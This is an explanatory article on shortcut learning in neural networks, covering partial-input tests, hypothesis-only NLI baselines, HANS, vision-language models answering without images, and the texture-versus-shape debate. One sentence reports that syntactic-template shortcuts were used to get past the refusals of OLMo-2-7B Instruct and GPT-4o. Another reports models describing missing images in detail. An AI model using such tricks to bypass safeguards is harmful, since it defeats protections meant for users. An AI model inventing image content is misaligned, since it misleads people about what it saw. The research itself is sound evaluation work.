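# Shortcut learning and hidden structure: how to test whether a model has learned more than appearances

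## What a shortcut is, and why hidden structure is hard to learn from appearances

Shortcut learning happens when a model gets the right answers by a rule other than the one its makers intended. The rule works on new cases that look like the training cases but fails on those that don't. For example, if an image classifier's training photographs show cows mostly on pasture, it can do well by detecting grass, but then miss a cow on a beach. A high score is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned about the world.

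*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the usual benchmarks but fails when the testing conditions get harder. A decision rule is any way of getting from an input to an output, so every trained network implements one, even if nobody can state it. One of the paper's examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals. It did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals it had not seen, because it had learned to recognise the hospital (from a metal token on the scan, for instance) and combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

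The same thing happens to animals. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that appeared to navigate a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, even though rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for odour, the apparent ability to distinguish the colours disappeared. Colour vision and smell predicted the same turns in the maze, so observing more correct turns could not have shown which sense the rats were using. The story rests on a personal communication from the early 1990s, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

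### Rules inside rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets, which they illustrate with the toy task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The largest set holds every possible rule, and most of these are useless. For example, "answer star if there is a white pixel" fails because moons have white pixels too. The next set holds the rules that fit the training pictures. Some of these overfit, meaning they fail on new pictures from the same source. The rules that also work on new pictures from that source pass an in-distribution test and form a third set. The smallest set holds the rules that also pass an out-of-distribution test, where the pictures differ from the training data in some systematic way. A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but fails the out-of-distribution test, while the intended rule passes both.

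In the toy task, the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. So at least three rules pass the in-distribution test: classify by shape, by number of white pixels, or by position. A plain three-layer network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance on test pictures where position no longer predicted the label. A convolutional network, which scans the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut, so how easy a shortcut is to learn depends on the learner as well as the data.

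However, nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the correct basis for sorting them. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and somebody who wanted to sort pictures by layout would call shape the shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) formally defines a feature as a shortcut only relative to another feature, and the evidence is how the model does on samples where the two conflict. This definition is more useful to a tester. It also means that a model that "passes out of distribution" has passed only the shifts that somebody thought of trying.

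### The models under test

A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a pair of networks trained against each other. One makes images, and the other learns to tell them from real ones. A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026) describes training as adding more and more random noise to real images until nothing recognisable remains, while a network learns to predict that noise so that it can remove it. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

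Some newer image generators have a different design from both of these. The Decoder's *Luma AI's Uni-1 could be the first real challenger* (2026) reported that Google's Nano Banana Pro, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Luma AI's Uni-1 build a picture token by token, much as a language model builds a sentence. A result about diffusion models therefore may not hold for the image generator in a current product.

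The vision-language models discussed here take in images and text and answer in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such a model into three parts: a visual encoder that turns the image into a list of numerical vectors, a language model that reads and writes text, and a fusion mechanism that lets the language model use the vectors.

### Four kinds of hidden structure

Vo gives a useful description of the problem all these models face. Behind a scene there is a state of the world, Z, made up of objects, relations and intentions, and a photograph and its caption are two projections of it. The model receives only the projections. Vo also describes a vision-language model as a machine that learns a shared representation of Z, but a tester shouldn't assume this, since whether a given model has done so is in dispute.

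Hidden structure here means whatever produces or constrains an appearance without being shown. The most literal kind is internal or occluded parts, such as the bones in a hand or a chair leg behind a table. The bones limit how the fingers can bend, and therefore which photographs of hands are possible.

The function of a part or a space is hidden in a different way. All of a door can be visible while its purpose, letting people walk through, is nowhere in the pixels. What the image holds is indirect evidence of purpose, such as a path leading up to the door or a floor behind it. (One experiment, described under "Looking for hidden structure inside the network", forced doors into a GAN's images to see where they would go.)

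Sometimes the hidden structure is a rule that relates visible features. *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the sun's height and the length of a shadow, which are both visible in a picture, while the physical rule relating them is not. This kind of hidden structure is the easiest to test because the tester can measure both features and check whether they agree, whereas function can't be measured directly in this way.

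The last kind of hidden structure is the state behind a sequence, such as the position on the board behind a list of chess moves or the forces behind a series of planetary positions. A model that represents such states and their rules has a world model, but a model can predict well without one. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that predicted planetary trajectories accurately but showed no leaning towards Newtonian mechanics when tested for one.

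### A constructed example: where does the door go?

This example uses invented numbers to show how a good score can hide a shortcut. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 building facades. In 960 of them the door is at ground level, and in the other 40 it is raised and reached by steps. The model's task is to predict where the door belongs on a facade with the door blanked out.

One candidate rule is "put the door at ground level". It describes a surface regularity in the pixels and is right on 960 of 1,000 facades, or 96%. The intended rule, "put the door where a person can reach a floor", is right on all of them. On a test set of 100 new facades, 50 ordinary and 50 raised, the ground-level rule is right on 50% and the intended rule is still right on 100%.

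Real models are messier than this, so we add two more rules. The first follows the intended rule but errs at random in 4% of cases. The second follows the ground-level rule but has memorised the 40 exceptions in the training set.

| Rule (constructed example) | Training facades | New facades, same mix | 50 ordinary and 50 raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground level | 96% | 96% | 50% |
| Where a person can reach a floor | 100% | 100% | 100% |
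| Where a person can reach a floor, with 4% random slips | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Ground level, plus 40 memorised exceptions | 100% | 96% | 50% |

The memoriser looks perfect on the training facades. On new facades in the usual mix, three of the four rules are indistinguishable, and one of those three is very nearly the intended rule. Only the balanced test distinguishes the rules. A small test in the usual mix may not contain the cases that matter, because a sample of 50 facades will include no raised entrance about 13% of the time.

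A shortcut can pass the balanced test too. The rule "if there are steps, put the door at the top of them; otherwise put it at ground level" scores 100% on everything in the table and involves no notion of people or floors. To catch it, the tester would need further cases, such as a ramp in place of steps, or steps that lead up to a viewing platform with no floor behind it. A pass excludes only the rival rules that the test cases were built to distinguish from the intended one.

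### Why training need not settle it

Several rules fit the data in the door example, as is usual in machine learning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this condition underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Which rule a learner ends up with then depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to favour some rules over others when several fit. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to four sources: the architecture, the training data, the loss function (the score that training tries to reduce) and the optimisation method. For example, the most common loss for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor that works.

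Networks tend to learn simple rules, but researchers have meant different things by "simple". *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) frames the question more clearly by separating a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

Their main experiment uses artificial data with two underlying features. The core feature agrees with the label in 90% of cases, and the shortcut feature agrees in 90% or fewer. They spread each feature across an input of 100 numbers and multiply it by a scale factor, which lets them make the shortcut larger in magnitude than the core feature without making it more informative. They train the model on 3,200 cases, then run it on a grid of 900 probe cases covering all combinations of the two features.

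From the probe answers they compute how much more closely the model's decisions follow the shortcut feature than the core feature. Since the shortcut does carry some information, even a statistically ideal classifier may make some use of it. They therefore subtract:

bias = (model's reliance on the shortcut) − (ideal classifier's reliance on the shortcut)

The result runs from −1 to +1, with zero meaning that the model uses the shortcut as much as it should and no more.

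When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied on the more prominent one. When the shortcut was prominent enough, they relied on it even though it was less predictive; one example model had a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased. Purely linear models were nearly unbiased, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to introduce the bias.

Hermann and colleagues support this with a theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks. In the linear case, sensitivity to availability cancels out exactly. With ReLU units (the common nonlinearity that passes positive values and blocks negative ones), the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *a* × *μ*, where *a* is the scale factor and *μ* measures how far apart the feature places the two classes. A predictivity of 0.90 corresponds to a *μ* of about 1.28, and 0.85 to about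 1.04, so the less reliable feature should dominate once its scale factor is roughly 1.24 times the other's. I wouldn't rely on that figure for a real network, since the proof uses approximations, but it suggests that a shortcut can dominate with only a modest advantage in availability.

The effect also appears in images. In one test, each image held a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two features. An 18-layer image network relied more on the circle when the circle covered more pixels, even when it was less predictive than the square. In another test, the network classified birds in Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds against water or land backgrounds. The bird was 99% predictive of the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell on those where they disagreed. Both changes were far larger than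 they would be for an ideal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour helped.

Outside artificial data, however, a shortcut's availability is hard to measure separately from its correlation with the correct label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability directly and found that it rose with this correlation. The measure could also miss a second shortcut that the network learned later than the first.

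### Does more data help?

In the door example, one would hope that enough raised entrances would eventually push a model off the ground-level rule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a reason to expect this, and a reason to worry about it. They treat learning as compression. The cost of a rule is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, plus the bits it takes to record the correct labels given the rule's predictions:

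total cost = description of the rule + *N* × (cost per example)

The penalty for a rule's description is counted once, while the penalty for its errors grows with the number of examples *N*. A crude rule therefore has the lower total penalty on small datasets, until *N* is large enough to favor a more accurate one.

For the constructed facades, the ground-level rule needs about 0.24 bits per facade to encode its 4% of exceptions, or about 242 bits over 1,000 facades. The intended rule gives a shorter total description only if the rule itself takes fewer than 242 extra bits to describe. With 4 raised entrances per 1,000 instead of 40, that limit drops to about 38 bits, so a learner gains little from learning the structure that explains the exceptions when they are rare.

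Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was 5 or higher. In one setting, colour matched the label three-quarters of the time and shape always did. Networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, and those trained on larger ones relied on shape. In another setting, label noise meant that shape matched the label only 85% of the time, while a watermark drawn from a large set of patterns revealed how to read the colour. Networks there relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes but switched to the watermark as the data grew. More data can therefore make a network drop a shortcut or adopt a more complex one. Across their settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, which is impressive agreement, though the networks were small and the images tiny.

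Architecture also matters. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) uses the predictivity and availability scheme to compare transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with plain feed-forward networks. The features were parities, meaning that the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of bits in a secret subset are switched on. Longer strings make the subset harder to find. Transformers coped better than feed-forward networks with unreliable features but worse with hard-to-extract ones. In one dataset, five easy cues were each right 60% of the time and a sixth, harder cue was always right. With 8,000 examples, both architectures scored about 99.9% in training, yet in most settings they struggled to use the perfect cue once it spanned ten bits or more. In this respect they behaved like the memoriser in the door table. The two architectures also differed in size and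 training settings, so the differences in their results may not be due to architecture alone.

The same bias towards simple rules can also help the tester. Both of Paren's architectures learned a 16-bit parity function perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible strings, although they could have memorised the examples instead.

### Generators have to model more, but only of what shows

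Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, which can ignore anything they don't need for the label, whereas an image generator has to produce the whole picture. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue that this difference helps generative models avoid shortcuts. They trained models to generate images for each label, then classified each new image by finding the label that made it most probable. On Waterbirds, a conventionally trained classifier scored 88.8% overall and 32.2% on its worst combination of bird and background. The generative classifier scored 96.8% and 79.4%. It also had the best out-of-distribution or worst-group score on the other four benchmarks, though on one of them, a set of online comments, its ordinary accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for the conventional classifier.

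This counts against the pessimistic view, but only partly. The bird is visible in the picture, so a training objective that penalises errors in the visible image will push a model to represent it. That objective will push the model to represent bones or purposes only as far as they improve the visible result.

The statistics that require fewer samples are also the ones models learn first. Bardone and colleagues tested how well a diffusion model removed noise from real photographs and from artificial images that shared only their average and their pairwise pixel correlations. For roughly the first 1,000 training steps, the model did equally well on both, so it was using only those statistics. After that, it did better on the photographs. In a simplified model, they proved that the number of samples needed to learn the pairwise patterns is proportional to the size of the input. For certain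 higher-order patterns, the number grows at least as fast as the cube of that size, unless their underlying causes are correlated with those of the pairwise patterns.

It is not yet clear whether networks favor simple patterns because they are simple. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of training dynamics, suggests that networks may instead favor patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that frequent patterns in nature happen to be simple. The door example can't separate these explanations, because the ground-level door is both the simple case and the common one, but an experiment with controlled training data can.

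### Two decisions before any test

The tester's first job is to write down both the intended rule and the most plausible shortcut before looking at any results. For the doors, the intended rule is "where a person can reach a floor" and the shortcut is "at ground level". The tester also needs to list some facades on which the two rules give different answers, because without them the results cannot show which one the model learned. Writing the rules down first also stops the tester from adjusting the intended rule to fit whatever the model turns out to do. It also exposes tests that have no right answer. Geirhos and colleagues point out that white noise is out of distribution for a model of natural photographs, but there is no correct label to give it.

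Which test to run depends on the tester's access to the model. With outputs only, the tester can remove part of the input and see whether the score drops (a partial-input test), build cases where the surface regularity and the intended rule disagree (a conflict test), or ask an image generator for a picture that the shortcut would get wrong. These tests need few resources and work on commercial systems, but the tester usually has to guess what was in the training data. Someone who can train a model can avoid this guesswork by planting a known rule in the data and varying how often exceptions occur, but has to work with smaller models. With access to the weights, the tester can train a probe, a small model that reads a property such as depth from the network's internal activations. Because a property can be readable there without influencing the output, the tester also needs to change the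 activations and check whether the output changes.

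## Removing part of the input to see whether it was needed

The partial-input test should come before any other, because it is the cheapest and requires no new test cases. If a model can answer questions about X-rays without the X-rays, its answers must be coming from somewhere else. The test goes as follows:

1. Decide which part of the input the intended rule depends on. For a question about a picture, this is the picture.
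2. Work out the baseline. Random guessing on four-choice questions scores 25%, but always giving the most common answer may score more, and the higher figure is the one to beat.
3. Score the model on the full input.
4. Remove the chosen part, change nothing else, and score the model again. For an image, this means sending no image, a blank one, or random noise.
5. Train a fresh model on the partial input alone and score it on held-out questions.
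6. Break the scores down by correct answer, in case the model is giving the same answer to everything.

Prompting the original model (step 4) shows how well it performs without the missing part, while training a fresh one (step 5) shows how much a model can learn to extract from what remains, even if the original never did. With 400 four-choice questions, guessing will usually score between about 21% and 29%, so a partial-input score of 28% could easily be chance.

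Suppose a model scores 60% on four-choice questions with the images and 45% without them. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's full score is 35 points above chance. It can get 20 of those 35 points (57%) from the text alone, and the images add the other 15. Dividing 45 by 60 gives 75%, which overstates how much of the model's performance comes from the text, because pure guessing would keep 42% by the same measure.

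### Answering without the premise

The best-known early results come from natural language inference. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, makes a second sentence, the hypothesis, definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). Since the intended rule compares the two sentences, a model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than the baseline.

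Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. Its only features were the words and word pairs that occurred in them. On SNLI, a large inference dataset, its accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of writing, its accuracy was 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with a baseline of about 35%.

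The cues came from the way people had written the data. Crowd workers saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis of each kind, and many of them used the same tricks. They added a negation to write a contradiction, and a reason or purpose to write a neutral hypothesis. For an entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The sample answers in the SNLI instructions followed the same pattern, which probably encouraged the habit. Length was also informative, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral.

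To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / ( *p*(word) × *p*(label) ) ]

This measure is zero when the word and the label are independent and positive when they occur together more often than independence would predict. Even the most informative words were fairly rare, so the classifier's success came from many small cues. Deleting a few keywords would therefore not have fixed the dataset.

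They then split each test set into questions the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and questions it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three full models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. Some of this gap may exist because the hard questions are harder in other ways. Keeping only the hard questions can also create a new shortcut. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, "no" becomes a sign that the answer is not contradiction.

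The problem was common. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a 2018 study by Poliak and colleagues in which models given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets.

A small gap between the partial and full scores may also mean that the full model is bad at the task. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a harder inference benchmark in three rounds and compared the language model RoBERTa with a version trained and tested on hypotheses only. The table compares those results with the earlier ones, using the calculation from the constructed example. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label for SNLI and MultiNLI, and one in three for the adversarial rounds.

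| Test set | Baseline | Hypothesis only | Both sentences | Share of points above baseline available without the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 86.5% | 63% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 77.0% | 44% |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 33.3% | 51.0% | 71.3% | 47% |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 33.3% | 42.6% | 43.3% | 93% |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 33.3% | 41.5% | 43.0% | 84% |

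Rounds 2 and 3 have the highest shares in the last column because the full model barely beat the baseline there, even though their hypotheses contain fewer usable cues than those in SNLI. The training data doesn't explain the full model's weak performance, since the same model scored about 86% on MultiNLI. A tester should therefore report all three scores, not just the share.

### Shortcuts that use both sentences

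Removing the premise can't reveal a shortcut that uses the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that inference models were answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. This rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer when the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words in a different order.

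The training data contained little evidence against the rule. In MultiNLI, 2,158 examples supported it and 261 contradicted it. Of those 261, 133 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could classify them correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to catch this. It covers word overlap and two narrower versions of the same idea: that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, and that it entails any complete grammatical unit within it. For each of the three, they wrote five sentence templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples from each template. (This makes HANS a conflict test, a kind of test that the next section covers.)

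BERT, then one of the strongest language models, scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% when the shortcuts gave the right answer. When they gave the wrong answer, it scored 16% on word overlap, 4% on unbroken runs of words and 16% on grammatical units. A model that was merely confused by unfamiliar sentences would have scored closer to 50%, the score expected from guessing, so these results suggest that BERT was relying on the shortcuts.

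Adding HANS-style examples to the training data raised BERT to 100% on every part of HANS. McCoy and colleagues also retrained the models with some sentence types left out. BERT then handled swaps of subject and object perfectly without having trained on them, but it failed completely on passive sentences. When it had trained only on passives that entailed their hypothesis, it labelled all the others as entailments too, and when it had trained only on passives that didn't, it made the opposite mistake. For passives, at least, BERT seems to have replaced one surface pattern with another.

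Newer language models have similar problems. Shaib, Suriyakumar and Sagun (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied syntactic templates, which are common sequences of word types such as adjective, noun, verb. If questions on one subject usually have the same grammatical form, a model can learn to associate the form with the subject, and this association can override what the question means. Using synthetic training data, they found that it could lower performance on factual questions about named entities in OLMo-2 models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. It could also be used to get past the refusals of OLMo-2-7B Instruct and GPT-4o. A partial-input test for this shortcut would keep the grammar of each question and replace its content words with nonsense. If the model still answers as though the question were about the original subject, the grammar is probably responsible.

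Finding a cue in the data doesn't establish that a given model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested the two separately on BERT and RoBERTa. A language model proposed surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any example, and their program kept those that correlated with a label in two separate samples of the training data. Another language model then rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct answer the same. For each rewritten example, they computed the change in the probability that the classifier gave to the suspect label:

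Δ*p* = *p*(label | rewritten example) − *p*(label | original example)

They counted a cue as used if this probability fell reliably, by more than about 3 percentage points on average. Of ten cues found in MultiNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. Neither model used the pairing of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, though its odds ratio for the associated label was about 10. On two other datasets, both of reviews labelled by sentiment, BERT used none of the 13 cues they could test. This is reasonable, because a review can lose one positive word and still be positive.

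In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 6 did not keep the correct label. When several cues occurred together, the rewrite often removed them all, so the effect of any single cue may be smaller than the reported figure. Still, testing a model on these rewrites gives much better evidence that it relies on a cue than a correlation in its training data does.

### Answering questions about missing images

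The same test works for vision-language models. *Chimera* (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 open models on four-choice questions about diagrams from Wikipedia. The most basic questions were about what was in the diagram, such as which colour represented a television channel. The models averaged 80.6% on these questions when given the diagrams. When given a blank image instead, they still beat the 25% expected from guessing, and some came close to their normal scores. *Chimera* puts the overall effect of language cues at about 15%, and larger models tended to depend on such cues less.

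Chi and colleagues had already tried to remove questions like these. While building the dataset, they had Google's Gemini attempt each question twice without the diagram, with the answers in a different order each time. They discarded the diagram if Gemini got the basic question right both times. Other models still used cues that this filter had missed, so passing one model's filter is poor evidence that a question needs its diagram.

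The wording of the prompt also affects the result. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images and videos from six benchmarks without telling the models. The four leading models from late 2025 that they tested kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. The models often described the missing image in detail, so a plausible description is no evidence that a model used an image. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy dropped. A tester who asks for guesses may therefore underestimate how many questions the model can answer without the image.

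The 70–80% figure is the ratio of accuracy without images to accuracy with them. As in the constructed example, both accuracies include points that a guesser would get, so the share of above-chance performance available from text must be lower. Asadi and colleagues have more convincing evidence from a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, which they trained on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on this benchmark therefore can't be good evidence of skill at reading X-rays.

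A newly trained model can also find cues that the models under test don't use. In *PragMatch*, Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026) built a benchmark for detecting sarcasm in image captions. A classifier trained on the captions alone scored 99.6%, so the captions contained almost everything needed to get the right labels. But when four vision-language models with no training on the task had to recognise both a sarcastic caption and a mismatched caption for the same image, three scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

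Removing the image can lower scores more on some types of question than on others, and a single average over a benchmark can hide this difference. In *SurgCheck* (2026), which covers images from surgery, removing the image lowered the score of a model trained for the task only from 79.4 to 72.6 on questions about the action being performed, and from 52.6 to 47.8 on questions about the action's target. Answering spatial and compositional questions depended more on the image. On questions that required locating one piece of anatomy relative to another, the model scored 11.1 without the image, compared with 20.3 when it had the image and a less leading question.

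Spatial questions can also contain a shortcut that a blank-image test can't detect. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, generated grids of coloured shapes with questions such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. In one version of the data, every red square is to the left of the circle, so a model can count red squares and ignore their position. The other version has extra red squares elsewhere, so counting them all gives the wrong answer. A model that counts all the red squares still needs the image, so removing the image won't expose the shortcut, but removing the words "to the left of the blue circle" from the question would. Belsare and colleagues trained one model on each version and found that widely used methods for highlighting the influential parts of an input couldn't tell the two models apart, so these methods can't replace removing the words.

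*RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), which uses CT and MRI scans, is one benchmark that passes this test. Models without the images scored close to chance on its multiple-choice questions, and their remaining accuracy came mostly from default answers. MedGemma-4B, a medical model, almost always chose "no pathology seen", which made it look excellent on normal scans and useless on abnormal ones (see step 6).

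### What a high score without the image leaves open

A high partial-input score shows that many of the questions can be answered without the missing part, but not that the model ignored that part when it was there. In the constructed example, one model might answer from the text whenever it can and look at the image only when it can't. Another might read the image every time and fall back on the text only when there is no image. Both could score 60% with images and 45% without.

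*SurgCheck* presents its text-only result as causal evidence that language cues let models bypass visual reasoning. By itself, the result supports only the weaker claim that the model could answer questions about actions and targets nearly as well without the image.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, swapping images as well as removing them. A medical language model that received only the questions scored 55.3%, beating two models that received the images. This was only slightly better than always answering "no", which would have scored 52.0%. On a subset where every finding was present, the text-only model scored 91.8%, but always answering "yes" would have scored 100%.

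They then replaced each X-ray with one from another patient. In some cases the new X-ray had the same correct answer as the old one, and in others it had the opposite answer. Among the answers that a model originally got right, they computed:

premium = (% changed when the correct answer flips) − (% changed when it stays the same)

The premium is zero for a model that ignores the image and for one that reacts to any new image without reading the relevant finding in it. Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its answers when the correct answer flipped and 25.7% when it didn't, a premium of 22.7 points. Its answers therefore partly followed the X-rays, even though it kept 64.3% of its originally correct answers with no image. Someone who had run only the removal test might have concluded that it mostly ignored the X-rays. That conclusion would have been justified for Mistral-Small-4-119B, which kept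 86.0% without the image and had a premium of only 1.4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The method of removal can also change the results. *PSF-Med* (2026), another test of medical models, found that a plain white image and random noise gave results within 2% of each other. Lotfinia and colleagues found larger differences between noise and no image. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 30.5% of the questions about findings when given no image, but to none when given noise. Gemma-4-26B refused to answer any of them without an image, so its removal score contains no information about the cues in the text. It is worth trying at least two kinds of removal and counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

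A model whose score drops sharply without the image may still be using a shortcut. For example, the pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals would have failed without its images. To find out what a model uses in the image, the tester has to keep the image and change what is in it.

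## Making the usual pattern disagree with the truth

A conflict test keeps the input whole but changes it so that the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. The raised entrances in the constructed door example and the HANS sentences both did this. The model's answers indicate which rule it follows, if the tester thought of the right shortcut and didn't change anything else that matters.

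The tester starts by listing candidate cues. Ravuru and Srivastava use a broad definition, in which an attribute is a candidate if knowing it changes the probability of a label:

*p*(label | attribute) ≠ *p*(label)

The intended feature also meets this definition, since the shape of a cow predicts the label "cow". The tester can therefore use statistics to find candidate cues, but has to decide which ones the model shouldn't use.

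For each cue, the tester then builds conflict cases, where the cue and the truth disagree, and pairs each with an ordinary case that is as similar as possible but where they agree. If the model also fails the ordinary cases, the pictures may be unclear or the task too hard.

Answers to the conflict cases fall into three groups: those that follow the truth, those that follow the cue and those that follow neither. Suppose an image classifier sees 200 pictures in which an object has the shape of one category and the surface texture of another, and the intended rule is to go by shape. It names the shape's category 50 times, the texture's category 120 times and something else 30 times. The usual "shape bias" score leaves out the last group:

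shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers) = 50 / 170 = 29%

The model followed shape in 25% of all 200 cases, texture in 60% and neither in 15%. Leaving out the 30 cases where it followed neither makes little difference here, but it can make a large one, as two more invented models show.

| Constructed example, 200 conflict cases | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
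| First model | 50 | 120 | 30 | 29% |
| Second model | 10 | 24 | 166 | 29% |
| First model after training that disrupts texture | 50 | 20 | 130 | 71% |

The second model has the same score as the first, although it recognises neither cue in 83% of the pictures. In the last row, the model gives no more shape answers, but its score rises to 71% because it has become worse at recognising textures.

### Texture against shape

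The best-known conflict test in computer vision comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, recognise objects by shape, as people do. They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 of textures by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. This produced 1,280 conflict images in 16 categories, including a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. Ten people also saw each conflict image for a fraction of a second and were told there was no right or wrong answer.

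Among answers that matched one of the two categories, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 (a 50-layer convolutional network) chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. A substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, so the preference for texture came from the training data and wasn't fixed by the architecture. They also tested a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. When it was trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, its top five predictions included the right label for 70.0% of the images. When it was trained and tested on the repainted version, this fell to 10.0%.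 Evidently, a network can do well on ordinary ImageNet using local detail alone.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, disagree with the 2018 conclusion and make three objections to the images and procedure:

- The texture pictures also carried colour and fragments of shape, so an answer that followed "texture" may have followed one of these.
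- Style transfer covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture more of the picture than the shape had.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They also distinguish preferring a cue from relying on it. When two cues conflict, a network might follow the more prominent one, yet depend on the other in ordinary pictures.

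Their own experiment therefore had no conflicts. They suppressed one feature at a time and measured how much of its normal accuracy each model kept. They suppressed texture by smoothing surfaces with a filter that preserves edges, and shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the parts.

| Share of normal accuracy kept | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
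|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on images with text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape. The same architecture did much better with a modern training recipe, so the architecture alone doesn't determine this reliance. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture.

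However, the 80% and 28% figures aren't quite comparable, because the shuffle removed more of the shape signal than the smoothing removed of the texture signal. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing left about 52% of the texture signal, while the finer shuffle left about 18% of the shape signal. Stronger smoothing might have lowered the 80% considerably. They acknowledge that some texture survives smoothing, and that shuffling adds artificial block edges that could themselves confuse a network. The coarse shuffle is also a weak test of overall shape, since people barely noticed it.

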